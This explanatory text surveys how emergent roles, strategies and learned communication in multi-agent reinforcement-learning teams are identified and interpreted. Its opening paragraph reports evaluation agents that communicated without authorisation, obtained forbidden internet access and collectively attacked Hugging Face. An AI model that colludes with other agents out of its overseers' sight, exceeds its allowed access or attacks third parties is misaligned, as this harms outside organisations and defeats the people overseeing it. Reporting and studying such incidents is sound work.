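In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its language models could find and exploit flaws in software. Each agent had its own task, and OpenAI intended the agents to have no contact with each other. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some agents assigned work to others, and some risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the group. OpenAI had not trained the agents as a team for this evaluation. However, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), part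 of the models' training had let agents delegate work and communicate, and the company believes that the unauthorised collaboration grew out of this. OpenAI's technical report adds that, in rare cases during training, agents improvised ways to collaborate without the official tool, and that training reinforced this behaviour. The evidence comes from OpenAI's own review of its models' written reasoning, and METR did not examine how the behaviour arose. The incident is therefore a borderline case, because the agents learned to collaborate during training but formed this particular team during the test.

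### Deriving the behaviour from the reward

| Case | What earned reward | What the agents did | Could anyone have derived it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag | winning, through learned weights on game events | guarded one base, waited in the other, followed the flag carrier | the tactics, but not when they would appear |
| Football | winning, goals, moving towards the ball, sending it goalwards | chased the ball, then split up and passed | the chasing, and passing as a likely tactic |
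| Pricing | each firm's own profit | kept prices above the competitive level | that it was possible, but not how high prices would go |
| OpenAI's evaluation | a score for each agent's own task | pooled their work and attacked another company | attempts to cheat, but hardly the collective attack |

A designer could have worked out the main tactics in the two games from the rules. A team cannot score while its own flag is missing, so defence is useful. A lost flag eventually reappears at its base, so it makes sense to wait for it in the opponents' base. Human players had worked this out long before. But the rules do not determine which of these tactics an agent will learn, or whether it will keep them. For example, only agents whose memory worked on two timescales learned to wait in the opponents' base.

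The obvious analysis of the pricing firms treats each period separately and wrongly predicts a price of 1.473. Treating the periods as a repeated game shows that threats can sustain high prices, but not which price two Q-learners will settle on. That depends on how many prices they can choose from and how long they explore, which are not part of the reward. The result would also be unwanted by the firms' customers but welcome to their owners.

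The score in OpenAI's evaluation would have been even less useful for predicting what the agents did. Attempts to cheat were foreseeable, since OpenAI describes cheating for reward as a long-standing problem. But an agent that cares only about its own score has little reason to sacrifice its task for others, and OpenAI found that the attack did not improve the agents' scores. Most of them already had the correct answer and wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. An analyst could not have predicted that mistake from the scoring rule, which contained no such check. Observing the agents gave a better warning, because in late May, about six weeks before the attack, a team at OpenAI saw an agent use an improvised message board and gain internet access that it was not allowed to have.

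## How roles and strategies in a trained team are identified

Identifying roles and strategies in a trained team means reducing millions of recorded steps to a description a person can use, such as "one drone scouts and the other two follow". A *role* is a pattern of behaviour that one agent keeps up for a while, often because it specialises in part of the task. Researchers look for roles and strategies in recorded behaviour, inside the agents' networks, and in how the team's results change when one agent changes.

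### Counting events

In the simplest method, researchers choose an event, such as a pass. They save copies of the policies during training, let each copy play many episodes, and plot how often the event occurs. The box and ramp figures in hide-and-seek came from such counts. The counts take little work and are easy to check, but they miss any behavior that nobody thought to count.

A team's return isn't enough to identify its strategy, because different strategies can earn similar returns. In *Beyond Rewards*, Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) trained three agents 50 times in a landscape with three hills, where climbing any hill earned a reward. Two of the runs ended with similar returns, although the agents had settled on different hills.

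### Clustering recorded behaviour

Clustering lets a program propose the categories. The method in *Beyond Rewards* needs only recorded states and actions, not the rewards or the policies. A neural network compresses each recorded episode into a short list of numbers, a *code*, for the team and another for each agent. A second network has to reproduce each agent's actions from the state and that agent's code. Training maximises

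(log-probability of the recorded actions) − β × (D₁ + D₂),

where D₁ measures how far the agents' codes stray from what the team code would predict, D₂ measures how far the team code strays from its expected distribution, and β sets the weight of both. Episodes with similar codes form clusters, and a person watches examples from each cluster to name it.

It is useful to have codes for both the team and the individual agents. In one game, two agents earned a reward if both stood in region A or if one stood in A and the other in B, but not if both stood in B. Each agent learned to go to either region, which allows four combinations, but the team codes formed only three clusters, one for each rewarded combination. In one training run, the team kept switching between two of these strategies, and the individual codes showed that one agent had settled on a region while the other kept changing regions.

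Omidshafiei and colleagues took four hide-and-seek policies that OpenAI had labelled by phase, recorded 100 games from each, and clustered the mixed recordings without the labels. The clusters matched the labels well. However, they judged the match from plots, and the policies came from phases that a person could easily tell apart.

A numerical test divided the hill-climbing episodes into five equal groups by how far apart the agents finished. A small network given only the team code picked the right group 54 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. This is weaker evidence of prediction than it looks, because the code summarises the whole episode, including its end.

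The number of clusters is partly the analyst's choice. In *k-means*, a common algorithm, the analyst chooses the number of clusters, K, in advance. The algorithm then places K centres among the codes and assigns each episode to the nearest one. In the two-region game, the average distance between an episode and the centre of its cluster barely changed, from 0.18 with four clusters to 0.16 with 16, which makes sense if there are only three strategies. In the hill-climbing task, it fell from 0.46 to 0.17. Three agents and three hills allow 27 final arrangements, so 16 clusters may still be too few. The number of strategies reported for a team may therefore depend as much on the analyst's settings as on the team's behaviour.

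### Probing a network's activations

A policy with memory may hold information that its actions do not yet show. To look for it, researchers record the network's *activations*, the numbers its internal units produce during play. They label each moment with a fact, such as whether the teammate is carrying the flag, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict that label from the activations. They then test the probe on moments not used to train it.

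Jaderberg and colleagues report that the internal representation of their capture the flag agents encodes high-level knowledge of the game, and they also clustered the activations. This kind of evidence can reveal what an agent has registered before it acts on it, but a successful probe does not prove that the policy uses the information. A teammate's position might be recoverable simply because the teammate was on the screen. To establish that the policy uses the information, researchers have to change the agent's situation and see whether its action changes, as Liu and colleagues did when they moved a football player's teammate.

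### Training a team to have roles

Designers can also build roles into training and identify them afterwards. In *ROMA*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2020) gave each agent a role made up of three numbers. At every step, a network called the role encoder computes a probability distribution over roles from the agent's observation, and the program draws a role from it. Another network turns the role into weights for the network that scores the agent's actions, so agents with similar roles follow similar rules.

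Roles could flicker from one step to the next, so the researchers wanted them to be *identifiable* from an agent's longer-term behaviour. Their objective is to maximise the conditional mutual information

I(τᵢ; ρᵢ | oᵢ),

which measures how much agent i's role ρᵢ reveals about its history τᵢ to someone who already knows its current observation oᵢ. They could not compute this directly, so they trained a further network, q, to guess the role from the history, and minimised the average of

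KL[p(ρᵢ | oᵢ) ‖ q(ρᵢ | τᵢ, oᵢ)].

Here p is the distribution from the role encoder, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and larger the more they differ.

This objective has a problem. The encoder uses only the current observation, so once that observation is fixed, the history adds no information about the role, and the mutual information is exactly zero. In practice the loss probably just favours roles that are easy to predict from an agent's history. This fits the experiments, in which the loss made training more stable but improved results only slightly on its own.

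A second loss, for specialisation, helped more. It requires that, for any two agents, either one agent's role fits the other's history or their histories differ. It also keeps the number of differing pairs small. The researchers tested ROMA in battles from the video game StarCraft II. On a map with three types of unit, the learned dissimilarity was about 0.96 between units of different types and 0.08 between units of the same type. A version without the two losses never won on this map.

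In another battle, between identical soldiers, ROMA's roles grouped agents by position at step 1, by remaining health at step 8, and by both at step 19, so a label an analyst attached at the start would soon have been wrong. ROMA's roles also can't show what roles an ordinary team would have formed, because its training pushes agents to form roles.

*RODE*, by Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2020), defines a role as a list of permitted actions. A network learns a representation of each action by predicting how it affects the agent's next observation and the team's reward. After 50,000 steps of experience, k-means groups actions with similar effects into a preset number of lists. A *role selector* then gives each agent a list at regular intervals, and the agent must choose from it until the next assignment. On a map with 24 identical enemies, the learned representations formed three groups: attacks,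 moves towards the enemy and moves away.

RODE did no better than QMIX, a standard value-decomposition method, when its action lists were random instead of grouped by effect, so the grouping clearly mattered. Policies trained with six agents also won half their games on an unseen map with three times as many agents, without further training. The main advantage for an analyst is that an agent cannot take an action outside its current list, at least until the next assignment. The list does not determine which permitted action the agent will choose.

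### Measuring how differently agents behave

Comparing two networks' weights does not show how differently they behave, since different weights can produce the same behaviour. Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *System Neural Diversity*, instead feed the same observation to both policies and compare the resulting action distributions. Their measure, System Neural Diversity (SND), uses the Wasserstein distance, the least cost of moving the probability in one distribution to match the other. For two normal distributions with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, it is

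W = √[(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²].

The average of W over observations recorded during play gives the distance d(i, j) between agents i and j. For n agents, SND is the average distance over all pairs:

SND = [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ d(i, j), summed over i < j.

Suppose two drones each choose an eastward speed in metres per second. When both observe "open field", drone 1's distribution has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, and drone 2's has mean −1 and standard deviation 0.5, so W = 3. For "obstacle ahead", the means are 0.3 and 0, and the standard deviations are 0.9 and 0.5, so W = √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. If these are the only two observations, d(1, 2) = (3 + 0.5)/2 = 1.75. With only one pair, SND is also 1.75. If a third drone behaves exactly like drone 2, the three distances are 1.75, 1.75 and 0, and SND falls to about 1.17.

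System Neural Diversity (SND) is designed to fall when a team adds agents that behave like existing ones, because it treats them as redundant. When Bettini and colleagues divided teams equally between two goals, SND dropped from 1.49 with two agents to 0.81 with eight. An older measure, Hierarchic Social Entropy, rose from 1.49 to 1.91 for the same teams. The two measures capture different properties, so a report that a team became "more diverse" should name the one it used.

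SND can also miss a division of labour entirely. Liu and colleagues' football players shared one network, so they would have the same action distribution given the same inputs. Their SND would therefore be zero, even though they took different roles on the field.

In one test, two identical robots had to carry an off-centre load through a gap. Robots that shared a network earned the same reward as robots with separate networks, but the separate networks had much higher SND. When the researchers added noise to the trained robots' observations, the team with separate networks performed better. SND therefore measured a difference that didn't show up in the reward, although comparing two training methods can't prove that diversity itself made the team more robust. *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2024) describes a method that controls diversity directly.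 It splits each policy into a shared part and an individual part, then scales the individual part to reach a chosen SND.

### Dividing credit among agents

Agents that behave differently may also contribute unequally. A counterfactual test of contribution replaces one agent's policy with a baseline, such as hovering in place, and measures how much the team's performance drops. Suppose drones A and B photograph 100 patches together. A photographs 60 if B hovers, B photographs 20 if A hovers, and neither photographs any if both hover. The team loses 80 patches when A is replaced and 40 when B is replaced. These losses add up to 120, more than the team's 100, because both include the 20 extra patches gained by working together.

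The *Shapley value*, from game theory, avoids this by averaging what an agent adds over every order in which the agents could join the team. As *MACIE* (2025) applies it to learned policies, agent i's credit is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

summed over every group S that excludes i. The value v(S) is the team's result when the agents in S use their learned policies and the rest use the baseline. Drone A adds 60 if it joins first and 80 if it joins second, so its credit is 70. Drone B's is 30, and the two add up to 100.

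The credit each drone gets depends on the baseline behavior assigned to inactive drones. Suppose inactive drones wander at random instead of hovering, and the team gets 40 patches when both wander, 90 when only B wanders and 50 when only A wanders. A's credit is then 50 and B's is 10, even though neither learned policy has changed. The test also pairs trained agents with baseline partners whose behavior they may never have encountered, so a low score can partly reflect difficulty working with those partners.

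*Collective eXplainable AI* (2021) recommends Shapley values for cooperative teams but notes that they give only average contributions, so they cannot explain a particular action or episode. Shapley values also take a long time to compute, even with random sampling, because the number of possible groups doubles with each added agent.

### How prey form a herd without a reward for it

Mi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards*, combined attribution with direct intervention to explain herding in a simulated chase. A predator earns +1 for touching a prey, and the prey receives −1. Turning and accelerating carry small penalties, and the reward has no term for grouping. Each animal observes at most its six nearest prey and six nearest predators. In an arena whose edges wrap around, prey facing predators learned to align their headings and move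 closer together.

The first of the method's two stages identifies what an individual prey responds to. The researchers used SHAP, which applies Shapley values to a network's inputs instead of a team's members. In data from 50 prey over 500 steps, the nearest predator's relative position had the strongest effect on turning, while acceleration depended little on anything the prey observed. SHAP also gave different weights to the two coordinates of position, although all directions in the arena are equivalent. The researchers attribute this to uneven data and SHAP's dependence on context.

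The researchers retrained the prey without certain inputs and tested them with 20 random seeds. Prey that could not observe their neighbours' headings still aligned and grouped, but prey that could not observe relative positions did not coordinate. Trained prey also formed compact groups when the researchers fixed their acceleration at its maximum. The retraining shows that the prey did not need to copy each other's headings, as agents do under the flocking rules from 1987, although an observer might well have thought they were doing so.

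The second stage uses an *Agent Response Map*. The researchers freeze a moment in the chase and place a virtual prey, invisible to the others, at one point in the arena. They compute what it would observe, feed that to the trained network, and record the output. Repeating this across the arena maps how a prey would turn at each location.

The map showed a sharp change in turning along the boundary of the predators' *Voronoi diagram*, which divides the arena into regions by which predator is nearest. Prey on opposite sides of the boundary turn in different directions to escape their nearest predator. These turns bring both towards the boundary, so a herd can form there even if no prey seeks company.

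Several measurements support this explanation. The gradient of the turning response was about 40 near the boundary and less than 5 elsewhere. With stationary predators, the prey stayed about 0.05 simulator units from the boundary. They drifted when the predators moved but returned within 30 seconds of the predators stopping, at all four speed ratios tested. After a sudden push, they stayed within 0.15 units of the boundary and quickly came back. Under three hand-written flocking models, the prey settled at about 0.10 units and strayed beyond 0.15, but this comparison is weak evidence because those models were not built to follow the boundary.

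In a walled arena, the researchers made each prey observe the nearest predator as being at the prey's own position, which removed any direction of escape. The prey swirled steadily without hitting the walls. The critic gave lower values near the walls, consistent with the penalty for touching them. The explanation based on Voronoi boundaries still doesn't account for why prey in the open arena also aligned when no predators were present, since there is no such boundary without predators.

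The evidence from the second task, in which robots had to fill a star or the letter B, is less convincing. Maps of the critic's output peaked in the empty centre of the shape, and the peak moved to the edge as the centre filled. Mi and colleagues interpret this as robots learning to explore unoccupied areas, but the reward already required this, along with staying inside the shape and avoiding collisions. The critic also estimates only how good a position is, so its map does not directly show what a robot will do there.

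### Predicting behaviour in new situations

Most of these descriptions summarise situations the team has already visited. Bettini and colleagues do this deliberately for SND, sampling observations from play because policies may behave in undefined ways on observations that were not in their training. However, those unfamiliar observations are often the most important ones for a safety analyst.

A small change in conditions can also make a correct description wrong. In *Emergent aggregation from collective foraging*, Muñoz-Gil, Lopez-Incera and colleagues (2026) studied agents rewarded for finding resources, not for grouping. As the agents' visual range grew, they switched sharply from individual to collective search and began to gather in groups. An analyst who had watched only agents with a short visual range would have described them as solitary.

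A strategy label is more useful if it leads to a prediction that can fail. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) tests its clusters this way during play. It groups recorded behaviour with k-means and chooses the number of clusters by silhouette analysis, which measures how well separated they are. When an agent meets a new partner, it uses each cluster to predict the partner's next action and gives more weight to the clusters that predict well. In a cooking game, these agents worked better overall with unfamiliar partners, including people, than agents using the comparison methods. The paper limits its claim to partners with strategies similar to those in the training data. If a partner played very differently, the agent would still have to choose among the clusters it knows.

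## How learned communication is interpreted

Agents in many trained teams also send each other messages, which could help an analyst understand the team's plans. A drone's message, for example, could reveal what the drone has seen or is about to do. In most research on learned communication, the designers supply only a channel, such as one bit per step or a list of 32 numbers, and training determines what passes through it. The agents learn a *protocol*, a pattern of which messages they send in each situation and how they respond to them. An analyst has to work out both what agents send and how their teammates respond, because agents can send accurate information that no teammate uses.

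### Learning to communicate from the task reward

In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael et al., 2016), each agent chooses an ordinary action and a message at every step. The message has no direct effect on the environment or the reward. A sender therefore benefits from a message only if the recipient already responds to it correctly, and the recipient has no reason to respond until the sender uses messages consistently. Random exploration rarely produces consistent messages and correct responses at the same time.

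They compared two training methods. *Reinforced inter-agent learning* (RIAL) treats a message as another action. It uses Q-learning, as the pricing firms did, but with a neural network instead of a table. The network estimates the long-run reward of each action and, separately, of each message, and the agent usually picks the action and the message with the highest estimates.

*Differentiable inter-agent learning* (DIAL) connects the sender's network directly to the recipient's during training, so a message can be any real number. The algorithm can then calculate how a slightly different message would have changed the recipient's error (the *gradient*) and adjust the sender's weights accordingly. After training, the channel carries only bits, so DIAL processes the sender's output m differently in the two stages:

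training: m̂ = logistic(m + ε), where ε is random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

execution: m̂ = 1 if m > 0, and 0 otherwise.

The logistic function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When the noise has a standard deviation of σ = 2, it pushes an output of 0.5 to the wrong side of zero about 40 per cent of the time, but an output of 6 only about once in 740 times. Training therefore favours outputs far from zero, which lose little when the channel rounds them to a bit. Foerster and colleagues found the noise essential for successful training.

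A small example shows the advantage of passing gradients between agents. Agent 1 sees a random bit s₁ and sends a one-bit message. Agent 2 sees another random bit s₂ and chooses a₂, which is 1 or 2. The reward is r = (−1)^(s₁ + s₂ + a₂), which is +1 if the sum is even and −1 if it is odd. Until agent 2 uses the message, every message earns 0 on average, so RIAL gives agent 1 no reason to prefer one message over the other. DIAL updates agent 1 using agent 2's prediction error multiplied by agent 2's sensitivity to the message. Both vary with what agent 2 saw and did, so the updates do not cancel out. DIAL's update would also be zero if agent 2 were insensitive to the message, but a network with random starting weights usually has some sensitivity.

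In a larger task, the researchers had two agents each view a handwritten digit, exchange one bit per step for four steps, and then guess each other's digit. DIAL learned to do this, but RIAL failed. Another task was based on a riddle in which a warden takes one randomly chosen prisoner a day to a room with a light switch. The prisoners go free if one correctly announces that all of them have been there, and the switch is their only way to communicate. With three prisoners, both methods learned an optimal policy within 5,000 episodes. With four, RIAL agents with separate networks did no better than agents that could not communicate.

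### Averaged, targeted and coded messages

Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, introduced CommNet, in which each agent receives the average of the other agents' internal states:

cⱼ = [1/(J − 1)] × Σ hᵢ, summed over all i ≠ j.

Here J is the number of agents and hᵢ is a list of numbers from inside agent i's network. Averaging works for any number of agents, but the average doesn't show what each agent contributed. In one test, simulated cars had to cross a junction, each seeing only the cells next to it. With the simplest networks, cars collided in 20.6 per cent of runs without communication and 2.2 per cent with CommNet. On a harder map the figures were 26.9 and 22.5 per cent, a gap smaller than the variation between training runs.

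Das, Gervet and colleagues (2018), in *TarMAC*, let recipients weight the messages. Agent i sends a *signature* kᵢ, which describes whom the message is for, and a *value* vᵢ, which holds the content. Agent j computes a *query* qⱼ from its own internal state and receives

cⱼ = Σ αⱼᵢ vᵢ, with αⱼᵢ = exp(qⱼ·kᵢ/√d) / Σₗ exp(qⱼ·kₗ/√d),

where d is the length of the signature. The weights αⱼᵢ add up to 1 and are largest where signature and query match. *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that computing them for every pair of agents takes substantial computation.

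In one task, four agents each searched for a colour. These weights showed that when agent 2 passed over blue, agent 4, which was looking for blue, started attending to agent 2's messages. Agent 4 later reached the spot. Das and colleagues infer that the signature in agent 2's message probably held the colour and the value held the coordinates. This is plausible, but the weights show only whose messages agent 4 attended to, not what the messages contained or whether agent 4 would have gone elsewhere without them.

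A *codebook* limits agents to a fixed list of messages, each with its own vector, a list of numbers that training adjusts. The sender's network produces a vector with some random variation, and the agent sends the code whose vector is nearest. Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-Agent Communication via the Information Bottleneck Principle*, combined a codebook with an *information bottleneck*, which penalises messages for carrying more information than they need to. Training maximises

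λ_U × U − λ_I × E[d(X, X̂)] − λ_C × I(X; C).

U is the task reward, d(X, X̂) is a decoder network's error in reconstructing the sender's observation X from the code C, and I(X; C) is how much information the code carries about the observation. The three λs weight the terms. Raising λ_I sped up training, while raising λ_C gave simpler messages and a lower reward. *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization* (2026) adds a learned gate to this design. It reports 181.8 per cent better performance than agents without communication and a 71.4 per cent cut in bandwidth, though only in one synthetic environment.

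### Signalling and listening

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two requirements for communication. *Positive signalling* means that an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. *Positive listening* means that a message changes what another agent does. Most measures in use at the time detected only signalling.

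Suppose a target is equally likely to be at site A or site B. A scout drone sees it and always sends the correct letter. The *mutual information* between the location X and the message M measures how much the message reduces uncertainty about the location:

I(X; M) = Σ p(x, m) log₂ [p(x, m) / (p(x) p(m))].

Only two combinations of target site and message occur, each with probability 0.5, so the message carries 2 × 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25) = 1 bit about the target's location. That is the maximum for two equally likely sites, so the signalling is perfect. But the second drone flies to site A whichever message it receives, so it finds the target only half the time.

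An analyst might test for listening by measuring how well the scout's messages predict the second drone's actions over many flights. Depending on the rule the second drone follows, this test can indicate listening when there is none or miss it when it is there.

| The second drone's rule | Information between message and action | Effect of swapping the message |
|---|---|---|
| Fly to site A | 0 bits | none |
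| Find the target with its own camera and fly there | 1 bit | none |
| Fly to the named site | 1 bit | the drone flies to the other site |
| Fly to the named site if ordered to assist, or to the other one if ordered to spread out (each order equally common) | 0 bits | the drone flies to the other site |

Lowe and colleagues point out that one such measure, *instantaneous coordination*, can miss a listener whose response depends on the situation, like the drone with changing orders. They list a high score as sufficient evidence of listening, but the drone with its own camera would also score high. *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trains a classifier to predict agents' actions from the messages they receive, a method with the same weakness.

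Lowe and colleagues propose the *causal influence of communication* (CIC), which tests by intervention whether messages affect the recipient's actions. The analyst fixes a situation, feeds the recipient every possible message, and records its action probabilities for each. CIC is the mutual information between message and action within each situation, averaged over many situations. The published formula weights each message by how likely the sender is to send it. If the sender always sends the same message in a given situation, as the scout does, the formula gives zero even when other messages would change the recipient's actions. Giving every message equal weight avoids this.

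CIC values from different papers are also hard to compare. A message with no influence should score 0, but the lowest possible values in Lowe and colleagues' results are 1.386, 1.792 and 2.303, the natural logarithms of the 4, 6 and 10 available messages. *Emergent Communication with World Models* (2020) treats a value of 1.0, which is below all three, as a sign of extreme sensitivity.

In their main experiment, Lowe and colleagues had two agents play a one-round game with new random payoffs each time. Each agent saw both sets of payoffs, sent one of four messages and chose one of two actions. The mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action, called *speaker consistency*, was 0.202. The researchers then trained agents in a version where every message was replaced with a random one before delivery, so the original messages could not influence the other agent. Speaker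 consistency was still 0.198, and the average reward was 1.42 instead of 1.43. In the version with real messages, the causal influence of communication (CIC), which measures how much an agent's message affects the other agent's action, was within 2 per cent of its minimum in 89 per cent of games.

The apparent signalling came from the network's design. One network produced both actions and messages, and its last layer already grouped situations by the action the agent would take, so even an untrained message output gave a speaker consistency of 0.171. Using separate networks reduced it to 0.028. DIAL and TarMAC also compute actions and messages from shared layers, so a correlation between an agent's messages and its own actions would be weak evidence of communication there too. The reconstruction term in Tucker and colleagues' objective also rewards signalling, because a decoder can recover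 an observation whether or not any teammate acts on the code.

The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) defines listening more broadly, to include processing a message and then disregarding it. That definition may suit the study of language, but an analyst who wants to predict a team's behaviour needs the stricter one.

### Removing messages and comparing their similarity

Setting a team's messages to zero is an unreliable test of whether the team needs them, because a network that has never received all zeros may fail on them even if the messages carried nothing useful. Lowe and colleagues therefore recommend training teams from scratch with and without the channel. This comparison shows whether communication helps in the task, but not what a particular team's messages do. To study those, an analyst can replace a message with a real one from another episode, which keeps the input more familiar.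 The analyst then has to follow the episode for a while, since a message can enter an agent's memory and change an action many steps later.

*Topographic similarity* measures whether similar situations produce similar messages. For many pairs of situations, the analyst measures the distance between the situations and the distance between their messages, then correlates the two. If the correlation is high, the analyst can guess the rough meaning of an unfamiliar message from the messages nearest to it.

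Tucker and colleagues made a closely related measurement in a game where a sender described a colour and a recipient had to tell it from another. The squared correlation was 0.97 for codebook messages and 0.76 for symbols with no built-in similarity. This correlation still measures only signalling, and a low value doesn't make a code useless, since "A" and "B" work as arbitrary names for two sites.

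### Why protocols resist translation

A protocol is a convention of one training run, and another run may produce a different one, so an analyst may need a new dictionary of its symbols after every retraining. One dictionary may not cover a whole team, because agents can use the same symbol differently when sending and when receiving. *Emergent Language* describes the result as separate codes instead of a common language.

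A message may also have no meaning by itself. In the digit game, agents spread each digit over four one-bit messages, and a single bit could not identify the digit. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) extends the definition of signalling to messages that refer to an earlier observation and an earlier message together. Silence can also be informative. Most messages between the CommNet cars were close to zero, and a recipient could learn to treat a near-zero message as a sign that the road was clear.

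Some agents coordinate without using the communication channel. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) cites several studies in which agents seemed to be communicating but had settled on non-verbal strategies. If drones can see each other, a sharp turn can work as a signal, which would not appear in a log of radio messages. Agents may not even need a signal. In Sukhbaatar and colleagues' junction, cars coming from the left never gave way, a rule that the others could learn without any message.

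### Decoding particular protocols

Foerster and colleagues decoded the three-prisoner protocol by sampling 1,000 episodes and summarising the behaviour as a decision tree. After the second day, the switch position recorded whether one or two prisoners had already visited the room. This decoding worked because the switch had two positions and an episode lasted at most six days.

With longer messages, researchers usually decode only part of the protocol. Sukhbaatar and colleagues reran the junction with only two cars and examined three clusters of messages. Cars sent the messages in each cluster consistently from one location or a pair of locations, and the other car tended to brake where the two might collide. This is evidence of both signalling and listening, but it is weaker than evidence from an intervention because the researchers recorded the messages without changing them. *Emergent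 Communication with World Models* decodes a message by turning it and the recipient's own observation into a picture of what the recipient now expects, such as the end of the left corridor.

Tucker and colleagues compared their agents' communication with human language using a survey of colour naming in 110 languages. They gradually raised the penalty on complexity during training, which made the agents merge colour categories such as yellow and orange. For each language they then picked the agent whose naming was most similar, and they needed the whole range of complexity to match the languages. Picking the best match from many agents shows that human-like naming schemes are possible under this training, but not that agents would settle on one unprompted. Colour was also convenient because researchers already had human names for the same set of colours, while no such survey exists for drone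 manoeuvres.

More recent work tries to make messages readable from the start. *AI Mother Tongue* (2025) builds its agents' symbols from a learned codebook. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, trained teams of five to seven simulated drones that communicated using a set of 128 codes. As a step towards proofs about the team, they fitted a decision tree to each drone's recorded choices, with the codes it received among the inputs. The trees chose the same action as the drones' networks in 97.9 per cent of new cases. Trees fitted to CommNet and TarMAC policies matched those policies 11.6 to 13.6 percentage points less often.

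Discrete codes therefore make a policy easier to imitate, but these trees do not show what the codes mean. Each tree had about 1,800 decision points, and the most common concerned the distance to the nearest target, the number of drones in range and the distance to the boundary. An analyst could compute all three from positions, without reading any messages. One property that Farooq and Iqbal check requires another drone to send a designated "found" code within ten steps of a target's discovery. A team could satisfy this property even if no drone changed course on receiving the code.

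### Lost and false messages

The harm from losing a message depends on how much the recipient relies on it. Cars controlled by CommNet avoided collisions in 90 per cent of runs even when they could see nothing around them. Messages were their only current information about the other cars, so losing the link would presumably have been serious.

The architecture also affects how missing and false messages change what a receiver gets. If one sender drops out of a CommNet average, each remaining message gets more weight. *Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) modifies TarMAC to weight each message independently, so a missing message gets zero weight and leaves the other weights unchanged. False messages are harder to handle. A CommNet sender could distort the average by sending very large numbers, and a hostile TarMAC sender might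 imitate signatures that attract high weights.

*Trust-Based Information Filtering for Robust Decentralized Execution of Pre-Trained MARL Policies* (Rudzītis and Chiumento, 2025) describes several defences against malicious messages. The method in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (2021) detects such messages and reconstructs them with a model trained to reverse the manipulations its designers anticipated. In a method by Sun and colleagues, an agent computes an action from each of several random subsets of its messages and takes the most common action. This guarantees its performance as long as only a limited fraction of the messages are false.

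Rudzītis and Chiumento trained three simulated drones to fly in a V formation with perfect communication, then corrupted the positions that the drones reported to each other by freezing them at old values, adding a constant offset or adding random noise. Their filter needs no examples of attacks and no retraining. It learns from 100 normal flights how reports usually change over time and relate to each other, and when a report looks unusual, it substitutes an average of recent ones.

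The filter reduced the average formation error by 6.8 per cent overall: 9.5 per cent for noise, 6.8 per cent for offsets and 3.8 per cent for frozen messages. These gains are small for a detector that scored 0.999 out of 1 on a standard accuracy measure, averaged over all three kinds of fault. The gain may be smallest for frozen messages because the filter replaces them with an average of recent positions, which is also out of date. Rudzītis and Chiumento suggest instead that frozen messages were hard to detect when the formation changed slowly, but the high detection score makes this less likely.

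The drones may also have relied little on the messages. Each one already had its own position and the direction and distance to its assigned place in the formation, so it could have kept its place with little input from its teammates. False messages don't affect a drone that doesn't use the messages, so a filter can't help it much. Swapping messages in normal flight would have shown how much the policy depended on them.

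The result may not carry over to learned protocols, because the designers chose to have these messages report positions. A drone can't jump fifty metres in one step, so a filter can recognise many false positions by their sudden changes. A learned message can change suddenly at any step for good reason, and a false message may look exactly like a real one.

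## Why co-trained agents fail with new partners, team sizes or roles

Agents that train together settle on conventions, such as what their messages mean, who goes first, who takes which role and which way to dodge. They can play almost perfectly with their usual partners but fail badly when a teammate follows different conventions, when the team grows or shrinks, or when its members switch roles.

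Suppose three drones have learned to divide a field into sectors. Training adjusted their weights only in situations that the three produced together. Once each drone kept to its sector, they rarely met, so they got little practice at avoiding each other. A new partner that flies in spirals across the whole field will meet the others all the time. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, describe this as a shift in trajectories, the sequences of states and actions that a team produces. The joint policy determines which trajectories the algorithm learns from. Replacing one member changes the trajectories, but the other members' weights stay the same. Neural networks often behave unpredictably on unfamiliar inputs, and an opponent could look for such inputs.

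A new partner can also cause a failure in a familiar situation. If two drones fly toward each other, and one has learned to veer left and the other to veer right, they will crash, however often each has practised with its old partner.

### Self-play and cross-play scores

Researchers measure the damage by comparing two scores. Let J(π¹, π²) be the average return when two policies play together, where the superscript gives the agent's position in the team. Let A and B be two training runs of the same algorithm with different random seeds. The *self-play score* keeps each agent with the partner it trained with:

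SP = E[J(π_A¹, π_A²)].

The *cross-play score* exchanges partners between the runs:

XP = E[(J(π_A¹, π_B²) + J(π_B¹, π_A²)) / 2].

E stands for the average over many runs. Suppose a safe pass earns 1, a crash earns 0, and each run is equally likely to settle on left or right. Then SP is 1 and XP is 0.5. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar example, in which robots from separate runs crash half the time.

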